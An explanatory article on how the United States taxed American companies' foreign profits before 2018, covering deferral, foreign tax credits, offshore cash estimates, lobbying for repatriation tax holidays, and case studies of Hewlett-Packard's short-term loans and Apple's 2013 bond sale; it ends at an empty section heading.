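# Offshore corporate profits and the lobbying for US repatriation tax holidays

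## How the United States taxed foreign profits before 2018

Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed most foreign profits of American companies only when a foreign subsidiary paid them to its US parent as a dividend. The parent then owed US tax at 35 percent, less any tax the subsidiary had already paid to foreign governments. Under this system, companies left more than two trillion dollars of profits in their subsidiaries and lobbied Congress for a lower tax rate on bringing the money back. Congress granted a temporary low rate in 2004 and declined to grant another. In 2017 it abolished the tax on most of these dividends and taxed all the accumulated profits at reduced rates, whether or not companies moved any money.

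Repatriation is the payment of a foreign subsidiary's profits to its American parent. The repatriation tax is the US tax due on that payment, after credit for foreign tax.

### Worldwide taxation and the separate company

According to the Treasury Department's *The Deferral of Income Earned Through U.S. Controlled Foreign Corporations* (2000), two decisions in the Revenue Act of 1913 made the later problems with taxing foreign profits possible. Congress taxed American citizens and companies on their worldwide income, and it treated each corporation as a taxpayer separate from its shareholders. The second decision was a change from the temporary income taxes of the Civil War, which had taxed shareholders on their share of a company's profits whether or not the company paid them out. Why Congress changed the rule is not entirely clear, but early advocates of the income tax seem to have wanted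 a separate tax on businesses mainly because it was easier to administer.

The United States taxed a foreign corporation only on income from American sources or from business in the United States. It counted any corporation with a foreign charter as foreign, regardless of where its managers, factories or shareholders were. An American company could therefore charter a subsidiary in Ireland, sell to the rest of Europe through it, and owe no US tax on the profits until the subsidiary paid a dividend, a postponement known as deferral.

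Deferral depended on the legal form of the foreign operation. An American company that sold to Europe through a branch, an office that was part of the company itself, owed US tax on the profits in the year it earned them. *Lessons the United States Can Learn from Other Countries' Territorial Systems* (Altshuler, Shay and Toder, 2015) compares a parent with a subsidiary to an investor facing capital gains tax, who chooses when to be taxed by choosing when to sell. Most active American business abroad went through subsidiaries.

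The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Economic Efficiency and Structural Analyses of Alternative U.S. Tax Policies* (2008), written by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress on tax bills, illustrates the value of postponing US tax by comparing two investors. Each earns $100, faces a 35 percent US tax rate and can earn 10 percent a year for five years. One earns the $100 through a foreign subsidiary and reinvests it there. After five years that investor has $161.05, pays $56.37 in tax and keeps $104.68. The other earns the $100 at home, pays $35 in tax immediately, invests the remaining $65, pays tax on the return every year and ends with $89.06. The example leaves out foreign tax, which would narrow the $15.62 gap.

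According to the Treasury Department's analysis, Congress could remove the conflict by giving up either principle, which would mean exempting foreign income or taxing owners directly on their corporation's income. From 1945 on, members of Congress introduced several bills to end deferral, and the last one before the Treasury study was introduced in 1992. None changed the basic structure. Congress instead restricted deferral for particular kinds of income.

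### The foreign tax credit and the remaining $15

The United States let a parent company subtract foreign income tax from its US tax bill, dollar for dollar, to avoid taxing the same profit twice. This credit also covered tax paid by a foreign subsidiary if the parent held at least 10 percent of the subsidiary's voting stock.

Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes give an example in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*. An American company earns $100 through a foreign subsidiary, which pays $20 of tax to the host country. At the US rate of 35 percent, the tax on $100 is $35. The company subtracts the $20 already paid and owes the remaining $15, but only when it repatriates the earnings. Until then, the subsidiary has $80. After repatriation, the parent has $65, the same amount it would have kept from $100 of profit earned at home.

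The same arithmetic gives very different results in other countries:

| Foreign tax on $100 of profit | US tax due on repatriation | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35 | $35 |
| $10 | $25 | $35 |
| $20 | $15 | $35 |
| $35 | $0 | $35 |
| $45 | $0 | $45 |

Thomas Barthold, the Joint Committee's chief of staff, used the case with $10 of foreign tax to explain the system to a House subcommittee in June 2015, as recorded in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Repatriation of Foreign Earnings as a Source of Funding* (2017). The repatriation tax made up the difference between the foreign rate and 35 percent, so it was largest where the foreign government had taxed the profits least. Some companies practised profit shifting, using internal prices, licences and loans to book profits in low-tax countries. The more they reduced their foreign tax, the more they owed when they brought the profits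 home, up to the full 35 percent.

The credit had a ceiling. A company could not use foreign tax to reduce the US tax on its American income, so in the last row of the table it could credit only $35 of the $45 of foreign tax, leaving $10 of excess credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of U.S. International Taxation* explains that without a ceiling, foreign governments could have raised their taxes on American companies at the expense of the US Treasury.

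But companies calculated the ceiling for all countries together, within broad categories of income, which made it much less restrictive. Suppose the company in the example repatriates its $100, on which it paid $20 of foreign tax, and in the same year repatriates another $100 from a country that collected $45. The US tax on $200 is $70 and the foreign tax is $65, so the company owes $5 instead of $15. Congress tried to limit this averaging, known as cross-crediting, by making companies calculate the ceiling separately for passive income such as portfolio interest. Companies could still cross-credit within each category, and they could also carry unused credits back one year or forward ten.

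The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that companies with excess foreign tax credits overall earned more than half of all active foreign business income. These companies might owe little or no extra US tax on another dividend from a low-tax country. The repatriation tax fell mainly on companies with large profits in low-tax countries and few heavily taxed profits to average with them.

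### Subpart F and passive income

Deferral encouraged companies to put investments into subsidiaries on tax-free islands and let the interest accumulate there. Congress responded in 1962 with subpart F, a set of provisions named for their place in the tax code. They applied to controlled foreign corporations, meaning foreign companies more than half owned by American shareholders who each held at least 10 percent. When such a company earned certain kinds of income, those shareholders owed US tax on it that same year, as if they had received it as a dividend.

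Subpart F mainly covered passive income, including interest, dividends, rents, royalties and investment gains. It also covered some profits from trade between related companies, because a group under common control can easily choose which country it reports a profit in. A factory in a high-tax country might sell its goods cheaply to a sister company in a low-tax country, which resold them elsewhere at a large markup. If the goods were neither made nor used in the sister company's country, the United States taxed that company's profit at once under subpart F.

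These rules did not cover ordinary operating profits, and Congress added further exceptions. From 2006, a rule Congress enacted as a temporary measure let one foreign subsidiary receive interest, royalties and dividends from a related one without immediate US tax, if the payments came out of income that subpart F did not cover.

If a subsidiary bought bonds with its operating profits, subpart F applied to the interest on the bonds but not to the profits themselves. The parent could owe US tax on the interest every year and still defer tax on the profits for decades.

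Under another Subpart F rule, an American parent generally owed tax as though it had received a dividend if its foreign subsidiary lent it money or bought certain property in the United States. Without this rule, a company could have avoided the repatriation tax by bringing its profits home as a loan. The rule had exceptions, however, which still left companies some ways around it.

### What other rich countries did

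By the 2010s most rich countries had stopped taxing their companies on dividends from active businesses abroad. Altshuler and colleagues counted only seven members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that had not exempted most or all active foreign earnings: Chile, Ireland, Israel, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States. Britain and Japan had switched to exemption only a few years before. *Designing a Territorial Tax System* (Pomerleau and Jahnsen, 2017) found that 29 of the 35 member countries exempted foreign dividends at least in part. It was written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that wanted the United States to do the same.

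Under full exemption, a company that earns $100 abroad and pays $20 in tax there owes no further tax when it brings the money home. Some countries exempted slightly less, such as France, which exempted 95 percent of foreign dividends. These countries often taxed the rest as a rough substitute for rules on dividing head-office costs between domestic and foreign business.

The American system, usually called "worldwide", differed less from exemption systems, usually called "territorial", than the labels suggest. Altshuler and colleagues point out that the United States collected little tax on foreign dividends, because of deferral and a generous credit, while most exempting countries still taxed some foreign income as it arose. Pomerleau and Jahnsen found formal rules comparable to subpart F in all but ten OECD countries. The Treasury Department observed in 2000 that long enough deferral could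 amount to exemption, since the return on the unpaid tax would eventually exceed the tax itself. In some cases that could take as little as ten years.

Despite these qualifications, a British or Japanese company could bring active foreign profits home with little or no tax, while an American company with low-taxed foreign profits could keep its tax nearly as low only by leaving them abroad.

### Undistributed earnings and offshore cash

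Public debate often confused undistributed foreign earnings with offshore cash. Undistributed foreign earnings were all the profits that companies had kept in foreign subsidiaries and that the United States had not yet taxed. Offshore cash was the part that subsidiaries held as cash and securities. The rest had been invested in factories, equipment, research and other business uses. To pay its parent a cash dividend from profits invested in a factory, a subsidiary would have to sell the factory or borrow against it.

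In August 2016 two members of the House, Kevin Brady and Richard Neal, asked Barthold for an estimate of total offshore corporate earnings. *JCT Estimates $2.6 Trillion in Offshore Corporate Earnings* (Brady, Neal and Barthold, 2016) contains the exchange. Barthold estimated about $2.6 trillion for 2015, which his staff had projected from tax returns showing $2.3 trillion in 2012. He cautioned that the earnings might include more than cash. Brady and Neal's press release nonetheless described the total as money "trapped overseas".

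In *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits*, Federal Reserve economists Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova (2019) gave a much smaller estimate for the cash, about $1 trillion at the end of 2017, most of it in US fixed-income securities. Their estimate is based on the nonfinancial companies in the S&P 500 share index and does not exactly match Barthold's in date or coverage, but it suggests that cash made up well under half of the total.

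Other estimates of the cash were higher. Investment banks and think tanks had put it between $1.5 trillion and $2.5 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. companies have repatriated $1 trillion since tax overhaul* (2019). The top of that range is close to Barthold's figure for all undistributed earnings, so some of these estimates may have counted both kinds of asset. President Trump said that $4 trillion would return, well above any of these figures.

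News reports often relied on a different measure, the permanently reinvested earnings in company accounts. These are foreign profits that a company tells its auditors it will keep abroad indefinitely, so that it doesn't have to record the future US tax as an expense. The research firm Audit Analytics put them at $2.4 trillion in 2015 for the companies in the Russell 1000 share index. This number is similar to Barthold's, but it is based on managers' stated intentions and doesn't show how much of the money was cash.

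### Holidays, deemed repatriations and the main dates

A repatriation holiday is a limited period in which companies may bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Companies that leave their profits abroad owe nothing extra.

A deemed repatriation taxes a company's undistributed foreign earnings as if its subsidiaries had paid them to the US parent as dividends. The company owes the tax whether or not it brings any money home, and owes it on profits invested in factories as well as profits held in cash.

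Politicians used the word "repatriation" for both tax holidays and deemed repatriations. David Reichert, who chaired the June 2015 hearing, said he had called it partly to establish what people meant by the term. The two policies also affect future profits differently. Citizens for Tax Justice (2015), an advocacy group, noted that a holiday leaves deferral in place and gives companies a stronger reason to accumulate profits abroad, because they may expect another holiday. After a deemed repatriation, the taxation of later profits depends on what else Congress changes.

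Congress eventually tried both. The dates up to 2011 are in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Repatriating Offshore Funds* (2011).

- October 2004: Congress passes the American Jobs Creation Act (the 2004 Act), which includes a one-year repatriation holiday. Most of the companies that take part use it in their 2005 tax year.
- February 2009: The Senate rejects a proposal for a second holiday from Senators Barbara Boxer and John Ensign.
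- October 2011: During a new corporate campaign for a holiday, the subcommittee's majority staff recommend against one.
- 2012: The campaign ends without a new law.
- December 2017: Congress passes the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act (the 2017 Act), which imposes a deemed repatriation and ends the repatriation tax on most later dividends.

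## Why companies kept profits abroad and the stock grew

The economist David Hartman showed in *Tax Policy and Foreign Direct Investment* (1981) that, under certain conditions, a tax on bringing profits home gives companies no reason to delay doing so. Economists usually date the argument to 1985, when it appeared in a journal. It concerns what Hartman called mature subsidiaries, which pay for their investments out of their own profits, rather than immature ones, which still depend on money from their parent companies.

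### A tax that never changes

Suppose a mature subsidiary has profits E left after foreign tax. The repatriation tax takes a fraction t of whatever it pays home, and money earns an after-tax return of r a year both in the United States and abroad. If the subsidiary pays the dividend now, the parent receives E(1 − t), invests it for n years and ends with:

E(1 − t)(1 + r)^n

If the subsidiary invests the profits itself for n years and then pays everything home, the parent ends with:

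E(1 + r)^n(1 − t)

These amounts are equal for any tax rate and any length of time. With $100 of profits, a 15 percent tax, a 4 percent return and five years, the parent ends with $103.42 either way. Waiting postpones the tax, but the tax grows with the profits, from $15 now to $18.25 in five years.

If the returns differ, the company should invest wherever it earns more after tax, and t still doesn't affect the comparison. In the Joint Committee on Taxation's example of two investors, the one using a foreign subsidiary ended $15.62 ahead because it earned 10 percent a year abroad, while the other kept only 6.5 percent a year at home after tax. If the home investor had also kept 10 percent, the $65 left after the initial tax would have grown to the same $104.68.

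Hartman's result holds only if the company cannot avoid the tax. A parent deciding whether to set up a new subsidiary can avoid it by not investing, so the tax may discourage the first investment. But Hartman believed most American companies abroad were past that stage. In 1979, reinvested profits made up 88 percent of US direct investment in separately incorporated foreign affiliates.

The formula fits profits invested in a factory better than profits invested in bonds, because subpart F already taxed a subsidiary's bond interest each year and the United States did not tax that interest again on repatriation. In the example, the tax due after five years would then be $15 instead of $18.25, so the company would gain $3.25 by waiting even if the rate never changed. That gain is modest for a five-year delay, and it would have been smaller at lower interest rates.

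### When the rate may fall

Hartman named the main exception to the result, an expected change in the tax. A company that expects the tax to fall or disappear should keep more money abroad, and one that expects it to rise should keep less.

A hypothetical company has $100 abroad and faces a 15 percent tax if it brings the money home today. It expects the rate in five years to be either 5 or 15 percent, with equal probability. If it pays the tax now and invests the remaining $85 at home at 4 percent a year, it will have $103.42 after five years. If it waits, it expects to pay an average of 10 percent of the whole balance, so the $100 must grow to about $114.91 for the company to break even. That requires a return of only about 2.8 percent a year, so the company can earn over a percentage point less abroad each year and still come out ahead on average.

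If the company can also earn 4 percent abroad, it ends with $109.50 on average by waiting, a gain of $6.08. If Congress never cuts the rate, it ends with the same $103.42 as if it had paid the tax at the start. It can lose by waiting only if the rate rises or it needs the money at home in the meantime. Even if the rate rises, it could delay the dividend again and hope for a lower rate.

The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2018), in *Tax policy colloquium, week 8*, calls this the option value of waiting and argues that it was the core problem with deferral. On this view, the size of the repatriation tax mattered less than Congress's inability to promise credibly that it would leave the tax alone. Companies would keep money abroad even at a zero rate if they thought Congress might one day subsidize its return. Shaviro adds that a dividend from a subsidiary to its parent only moves money within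 the same business. Its timing may have few consequences besides tax, so expected tax changes can easily determine when it is paid.

In *Repatriation Taxes* (2019), Curtis, Garín and Mehkari built a mathematical model of a company that operates in the United States and abroad and can borrow at home. In their main experiment, the company learns of a temporary tax cut a year in advance. It reduces its dividends from abroad during that year. When the cut arrives, it repatriates the money it held back, plus some it had planned to bring home later. They call the effect of the news a "shadow tax" because the prospect of a lower rate makes repatriation today relatively more expensive.

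A company may wait longer to bring profits home if it doesn't know when a tax cut will come. In the model, such a company steadily accumulates assets abroad, possibly for many years, if it thinks a cut is likely. Members of Congress introduced bills to reduce the repatriation tax nearly every year after the 2004 Act. Curtis and colleagues suggest that these proposals arguably kept more money abroad, although they were meant to bring it home. This prediction comes from a simplified model in which wages and other input prices don't respond to what companies do.

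Tax returns also provide some evidence. Earlier studies had found that companies repatriated less when the tax cost was higher, which seemed to contradict Hartman. Altshuler, Newlon and Randolph, in *Do Repatriation Taxes Matter?*, separated temporary changes in a company's tax cost from its permanent level. The cost might be unusually low, for example, in a year when the company had spare foreign tax credits. According to the summary in Blouin, Krull and Robinson's *Is U.S. Multinational Intra-Firm Dividend Policy Influenced by Capital Market Incentives?* (2010), dividends fell when the cost was temporarily high but did not respond to its permanent level. This fits Hartman's argument well and suggests that companies were choosing the cheapest time to pay dividends.

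### Permanently reinvested earnings

Accounting rules gave companies another reason to leave profits abroad. An American parent included a foreign subsidiary's profits in its published accounts in the year the subsidiary earned them. It normally also had to record the US tax on those profits as an expense that year, before it owed the tax, because the default assumption was that the profits would eventually be brought to the United States.

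A company could avoid this expense by declaring the earnings permanently reinvested. According to Barthold's letter, published by Brady and colleagues, the company had to show that it had specific plans to reinvest the money abroad and enough cash from other sources that the parent would not need the foreign earnings. It then disclosed the amount in a footnote, along with an estimate of the tax or a statement that estimating it was impractical.

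In the earlier example of $100 of profit and $20 of foreign tax, the parent would owe $15 on repatriation. If the parent records the $15 immediately, it reports a profit of $65. If it declares the earnings permanently reinvested, it reports $80. It pays the same tax that year in both cases. But if it later brings the money home, it has to record the $15 expense then, years after it reported the income. Managers who cared about earnings per share therefore had a reason to declare the earnings permanently reinvested and keep them abroad.

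In a survey that Blouin and colleagues cite, executives said that the accounting expense mattered as much as the cash payment when they decided whether to repatriate. Blouin and colleagues tested this against actual dividends, using confidential government data on 479 public and 98 private multinationals from 1999 to 2004. Public and private companies faced the same tax law, but private ones had less reason to worry about investors' reactions to reported profits. The public companies' dividends were more sensitive to the repatriation tax, especially at those with large permanently reinvested earnings.

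Blouin and colleagues estimated from these differences that concern about reported profits reduced repatriations by about $6.5 billion a year. That is about 1 percent of the $639 billion that companies had accumulated abroad by 2002, so the accounting rule probably explains only a small part of the build-up directly. The estimate doesn't count profits that companies shifted abroad because of the accounting benefit. It is also difficult to separate the accounting cost from the tax, since the two are equal in dollars and often arise together.

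Business groups valued the accounting rule. When standard setters considered abolishing it to bring American and international accounting closer together, a committee of the Financial Executives Institute lobbied successfully to have the question dropped. The committee said that adopting a foreign standard would have been "a disaster for U.S. companies". *Tax Reform*, a commentary from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposed another repatriation holiday, argued that the rule also created a standing lobby for holidays, because companies could report higher profits by declaring earnings permanently reinvested and then press Congress to let them bring the money home at a low tax rate.

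### Profit shifting

Profit shifting also enlarged the stock. A company that had developed a drug or software could transfer the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Other parts of the group then paid that subsidiary to use those rights. The payments moved profits from high-tax countries to the low-tax one, often with little change in where people worked or customers bought the product.

Moving $100 of profit from the United States to a country with no corporate tax saved a company $35 immediately, but it would owe $35 when it brought the money home. By Hartman's arithmetic, the company gained nothing if it eventually paid that tax in full and earned the same return in both places, but it gained if it could wait for a lower rate. In the meantime, it could also report $35 more in after-tax profit by declaring the earnings permanently reinvested. Shifting profits and waiting for a lower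 rate therefore each made the other more worthwhile.

*Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2019) estimates the cash and securities in each foreign subsidiary from 1998 to 2008, using a compulsory survey by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government's economic statistics agency. Over those ten years, multinationals' foreign cash grew by 440 percent, their domestic cash by 90 percent, and the cash of purely domestic companies by 80 percent.

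The money also moved away from the places where companies made their sales:

| Location of subsidiaries | Share of foreign cash, 1998 | Share of foreign sales, 1998 | Share of foreign cash, 2008 | Share of foreign sales, 2008 | Top corporate tax rate, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 9.0% | 2.0% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Bermuda | 4.2% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 14.6% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
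| Germany | 6.9% | 10.6% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 30.9% |
| Six countries with the most cash that year | 52% | 42% | 55% | 25% | 15.7% (average) |

Foreign governments contributed by cutting their tax rates while the US rate stayed at 35 percent. Ireland's fell from 32 percent to 12.5 percent over the period. But some companies could use these lower rates much more than others. Faulkender and colleagues found that 92 percent of the growth in foreign cash was at companies that both invested in research and made substantial sales between their own subsidiaries or to the parent. These companies owned patents and similar assets that were easy to move and hard for outsiders to price.

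One study attributes 79 percent of the rise in foreign cash, relative to company assets, to lower tax rates on foreign income. It calculated each company's tax rate by weighting each country's rate by the share of profits the company reported there, so a company that moved profits to Bermuda would lower its own measured rate. The 79 percent therefore includes the effect of companies' choices about where to report profits, as well as tax cuts by foreign governments.

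### How large the stock became

Estimates of the stock come from different sources and do not form a single consistent series:

| Year | Undistributed foreign earnings | Permanently reinvested earnings in company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $639 billion | $420 billion (S&P 500) |
| 2012 | $2.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion (Russell 1000) |
| 2015 | $2.6 trillion (projected) | $2.4 trillion (Russell 1000) |

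Blouin and colleagues cite the estimates for 2002. The later figures come from Barthold's letter, which used Internal Revenue Service data for 2012. Smolyansky and colleagues also give an estimate of $750 billion held abroad at the time of the 2004 holiday. If the totals for 2002 and 2012 are comparable, the stock grew by an average of about 14 percent a year, even though companies brought $312 billion home in 2005.

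The slower growth after 2012 may not be real. Barthold's projection for 2015 assumed ordinary growth in profits and the world economy, which works out to about 4 percent a year. The earnings that companies reported as permanently reinvested rose by about 10 percent a year over the same period, although companies may have been putting a larger share of their profits in that category.

Tax returns also show how much profit companies were adding each year. *Controlled Foreign Corporations, 2006*, an Internal Revenue Service study by Mahony and Miller, reports that subsidiaries controlled by American companies earned $509.5 billion before tax in 2006 and paid $98.6 billion of it to foreign governments. Mahony and Miller put the comparable profit for 2004 at $362.2 billion.

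The subsidiaries earned about $411 billion after foreign tax in 2006. They paid shareholders $188.6 billion, but some of this went to foreign shareholders and about a third came from earnings the United States had already taxed. Taxable dividends to American parents were $61.6 billion, about 15 percent of the year's after-tax profits. According to Hartman, subsidiaries paid out about 40 percent of their earnings in the late 1970s. The two percentages come from different kinds of data, and 2006 was probably a low year because many companies had just paid unusually large dividends under the tax holiday. Still, the stock of profits abroad would grow quickly if companies kept paying out about 15 percent a year.

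Cash made up roughly 40 percent of the profits held abroad, going by Federal Reserve and Joint Committee estimates. Smolyansky and colleagues found that before the 2017 Act, the top 15 nonfinancial holders had about 80 percent of this cash and kept about 80 percent of all their cash abroad.

### Other explanations for the cash

Companies hold cash for reasons unrelated to repatriation. Finance researchers usually explain cash reserves as a precaution by companies that might have trouble borrowing or cannot predict when they will need to invest. Foreign cash could also have grown because companies were doing more business abroad.

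Foley, Hartzell and colleagues (2007), in *Why do firms hold so much cash?*, proposed the repatriation tax as a further explanation. They compared multinationals over several years using the Bureau of Economic Analysis data. Companies with lower foreign tax rates, which faced a larger US tax on repatriation, held more cash in total and more of it abroad. The regressions did not separate differences between companies from changes over time, so the results could not show how much of the later growth the tax caused.

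The amounts in that study were also much smaller. Faulkender and colleagues calculate that a typical company in it held cash equal to 5.7 percent of its other assets, with 1 percent or less abroad. In their own later sample, total cash averaged 22.5 percent for all companies, and foreign cash averaged 8.9 percent for multinationals. Part of this gap arises because they calculated the earlier averages from logarithms, which gives lower numbers than ordinary averages. They say the two studies reached quite different findings, most likely because the samples cover different periods and therefore different tax regimes.

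Faulkender and colleagues then compared the precautionary and tax explanations by analysing domestic and foreign cash separately. Companies with more volatile cash flows, more research spending or less access to capital markets held more cash in the United States, as the precautionary explanation predicts. These characteristics explained very little about cash abroad. The tax rate was the strongest predictor of foreign cash. A rate 10 percentage points lower was associated with additional foreign cash worth about 7 percent of a company's assets. The tax rate had no clear relationship with domestic cash.

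The multinationals were also unlikely to need large precautionary reserves. They were more profitable than other companies and had steadier cash flows, and 45 percent of them had a bond rating, compared with 21 percent of the whole sample.

Research spending had made the earlier evidence hard to interpret. Companies that do a lot of research may need cash reserves because lenders find their projects difficult to value, but they also own the patents that make profit shifting easy. Faulkender and colleagues cite Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, who found that American multinationals held about as much cash as foreign ones once they excluded the American companies with high research spending. This counts against the idea that the US tax made multinationals in general hoard cash, but it is consistent with a large effect on the companies best able to shift profits.

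The Manhattan Institute commentary argues instead that large, profitable companies could pay for all the domestic investment they wanted out of domestic profits, so they had no use for the foreign cash at home. If tax were the main obstacle, companies with losses in the United States should have repatriated the most, because the losses could cancel out the tax. About 40 percent of companies with foreign income had such losses, but they accounted for only 13 percent of repatriated dividends.

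This evidence is weaker than it looks because a company that used its losses to cover the tax on a dividend could no longer use them against future profits, so repatriation was not free. Companies with losses may also have been smaller or had less foreign profit to bring home. And a lack of US investment opportunities does not explain why a company kept the money in its subsidiaries instead of paying it to shareholders.

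Companies could wait so long partly because they did not need the money at home. A company short of money would have had to weigh the chance of a lower tax rate against projects it could not pay for. One with ample domestic profits, or one that could borrow cheaply against its offshore cash, gave up very little by leaving the money abroad.

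## How companies used offshore money without bringing it home

US companies' foreign subsidiaries kept much of their cash in American banks and bonds, although supporters of lower repatriation taxes often called the profits "trapped", as Brady and Neal did in 2016. A parent company couldn't spend its subsidiaries' profits as its own without paying the repatriation tax, but it could borrow from the subsidiaries for short periods, or borrow from outside lenders while the subsidiaries kept the cash.

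### Foreign profits in American assets

Profits counted as offshore if a foreign subsidiary owned them, wherever the money was. For example, an Irish subsidiary could deposit $100 of untaxed profit in a New York bank, which could lend the money to an American business. The subsidiary still owned the deposit and had paid no dividend, so its parent owed US tax only on the interest. The same was true if the subsidiary bought Treasury bonds or shares in unrelated American companies.

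Section 956 of the tax code, the rule against bringing profits home as loans, did not cover these assets, which put no money into the parent's business. Stephen Shay, a Harvard law professor, told a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing in September 2012 that the rule also protected domestic competitors, which had no untaxed foreign profits to draw on (*Offshore Profit Shifting and the U.S. Tax Code*, 2012).

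In 2011 the subcommittee, under Senator Carl Levin, surveyed 27 large multinationals about where they kept these profits. Its staff published the answers that December as an addendum to their October report on the 2004 holiday. The companies had $538 billion in undistributed foreign earnings at the end of their 2010 fiscal years. Almost $250 billion of this, about 46 percent, was already in US bank accounts, Treasury bonds, shares and other American assets. According to Treasury & Risk's *Untaxed Foreign Profits Held in U.S* (2011), the companies gave Levin's staff details of their overseas assets that they did not disclose in securities filings.

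The subcommittee chose large companies, so the percentage may not hold for multinationals in general. But the 27 companies held a substantial part of the total stock, which was $2.3 trillion two years later, according to tax returns. The Federal Reserve economists' finding that most offshore cash in 2017 was in US fixed-income securities is also consistent with the subcommittee's.

These figures weaken the argument that repatriation would bring new money into the American economy. If a subsidiary sells $100 of Treasury bonds and pays the proceeds to its parent, the parent has $100 more to spend, but another investor has given up $100 to buy the bonds. Levin had proposed barring companies from investing their offshore funds in the United States. That would have moved the money abroad without giving the parent companies any more access to it.

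### Short loans to the parent

Section 956 exempted short loans from a subsidiary to its parent, with a 30-day limit on each loan and a 60-day limit on a subsidiary's total lending over the year. A loan that began and ended within one of the subsidiary's financial quarters did not count towards either limit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also applied the limits to each subsidiary separately, so a company with two cash-rich subsidiaries could borrow from them in turn.

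From 2008, Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, borrowed alternately from two offshore pools of its cash, one in Belgium and one belonging to a Cayman Islands holding company. Its tax department gave its treasury a calendar of lending windows, each about 45 days long. The Cayman pool could lend from January 2 to February 17, the Belgian pool from February 17 to April 2, the Cayman pool again from April 2 to May 17, and so on through the year. Because a loan from February to April would cross the end of a calendar quarter, Hewlett-Packard gave the two lenders different quarter-ends.

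The company was short of cash in the United States. At the end of 2009 it held $12.5 billion of its $13.3 billion in cash overseas, although only about 65 percent of its revenue came from abroad. The loans helped pay for its general American operations, including payroll and share buybacks. Levin said the American business borrowed between $6 billion and $9 billion continuously through the first three quarters of fiscal 2010. An internal presentation in October 2008 called the loans "the most important source of US liquidity".

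Hewlett-Packard's executives disputed how much the company depended on the loans. John McMullen, the treasurer, said that they were especially important in late 2008 because credit markets had frozen shortly after a large acquisition. Lester Ezrati, the head of tax, said that the balance had averaged about $1.6 billion over the latest two fiscal years, or 5 percent of the company's total debt. Ezrati also thought the subcommittee's staff had miscalculated the earlier averages. But much of the disagreement was about different periods, and the company could still have used the loans heavily before 2011 even if the balance was modest in 2011 and 2012.

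Levin's staff believed that at least one loan had been outstanding every day from February 19, 2008 to July 2, 2010. After the hearing, Hewlett-Packard said it had found 31 days without one. By that count, the American business still had borrowed foreign cash on about 96 percent of the days. The gaps were much longer from late 2010, with no loan on 169 of about 435 days by the company's corrected count.

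The hearing did not settle whether the loans were legal. Ezrati agreed that the loans would probably have been taxable if a single subsidiary had made them all. Ernst & Young, Hewlett-Packard's auditor and tax adviser, had warned internally in 2007 that the two subsidiaries should not lend to each other and that there should be no loan schedule. Hewlett-Packard said that the subsidiaries had never lent to each other and that its calendar showed only when loans were allowed. It also said that the IRS had reviewed the loans in its most recently completed audit of the company and had not objected. Levin called the loans' compliance "highly dubious", while Tom Coburn, the senior Republican, considered them legal and blamed Congress for writing the rules. The IRS officials at the hearing would not discuss individual companies.

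The loans gave Hewlett-Packard use of its foreign profits for more than two years with few interruptions. They were less convenient than a dividend because the company had to keep repaying one subsidiary and borrowing from another. The IRS might also have later treated the whole arrangement as a repatriation.

### Dividends from high-tax subsidiaries

Companies could also choose which subsidiary paid the dividend. *Barriers to Mobility*, by Graham, Hanlon and Shevlin, describes a method that the economists Rosanne Altshuler and Harry Grubert set out in 2003. A subsidiary in a low-tax country invests its cash in a sister company in a high-tax country. The sister company pays its own profits to the American parent and uses the new cash to run its business.

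Suppose the sister company has earned $100 and paid $35 in foreign tax. It can send the remaining $65 home with no further US tax. The low-tax subsidiary then replaces the $65. The parent now has the money, and the low-taxed profits are still abroad and untaxed by the United States. This worked only for groups with enough heavily taxed profits to send home.

Some companies used more aggressive transactions. The IRS issued notices against one group of these transactions in 2006 and 2007. Graham and colleagues think the notices probably ended many opportunities to bring money home tax-free. Michael Danilack, an IRS deputy commissioner, told the subcommittee in 2012 that such transactions were hard to find because many did not look like repatriations at first.

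Many companies brought some profits home in ordinary years, often at low tax rates. Graham and colleagues asked 406 companies what rate of US tax they paid on cash repatriated outside the 2004 holiday. About 42 percent did not normally repatriate anything, and another 23 percent paid 5 percent or less. The other 35 percent paid more than 5 percent, including about 12 percent that paid more than 30 percent.

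### Borrowing from investors

A company with good credit could leave its foreign cash abroad and borrow in the United States. Apple did this on April 30, 2013, when it sold $17 billion of bonds, then the largest corporate bond sale on record. It had $145 billion in cash, about $100 billion of it offshore, and no debt. It needed money in the United States because it had promised shareholders $100 billion in buybacks and dividends through 2015. AFP (2013) reported that Apple would pay 0.45 percent a year on its three-year bonds and 3.85 percent on its 30-year bonds.

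Moody's, the credit rating agency, estimated that Apple would pay about $308 million a year in interest on its bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Avoids $9.2 Bln in Taxes with Bond Deal* (2013). Apple could deduct the interest from its taxable income, which saved about $100 million a year and cut the net annual cost to roughly $200 million.

Moody's estimated that Apple avoided $9.2 billion in tax. At the full 35 percent rate, Apple would have had to repatriate about $26.2 billion to have $17 billion left after tax. The net interest would take more than 40 years to reach $9.2 billion, and in the meantime Apple's subsidiaries could keep earning a return on the $26.2 billion.

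However, Apple had only postponed this tax, and would escape it only if the law changed or the money stayed abroad permanently. If it had later repatriated the profits at 35 percent, it would have paid both the interest and the tax. The bonds are better understood as a cheap way to wait for a lower rate. Apple told the Senate in May 2013 that it did not intend to repatriate its profits at current US rates, according to PBS's *Watch Live*.

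Apple had other reasons to borrow. Its finance chief, Peter Oppenheimer, said debt would lower the company's overall cost of capital. Apple also kept issuing bonds after the repatriation tax ended. S&P Global (2021) lists bond sales of $8.5 billion in May 2020 and $5.5 billion that August, both at very low rates, followed by a larger one in 2021. So the tax explains why Apple borrowed in 2013 while holding so much cash, but it probably doesn't explain all of the company's later debt.

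### Companies that could not borrow so easily

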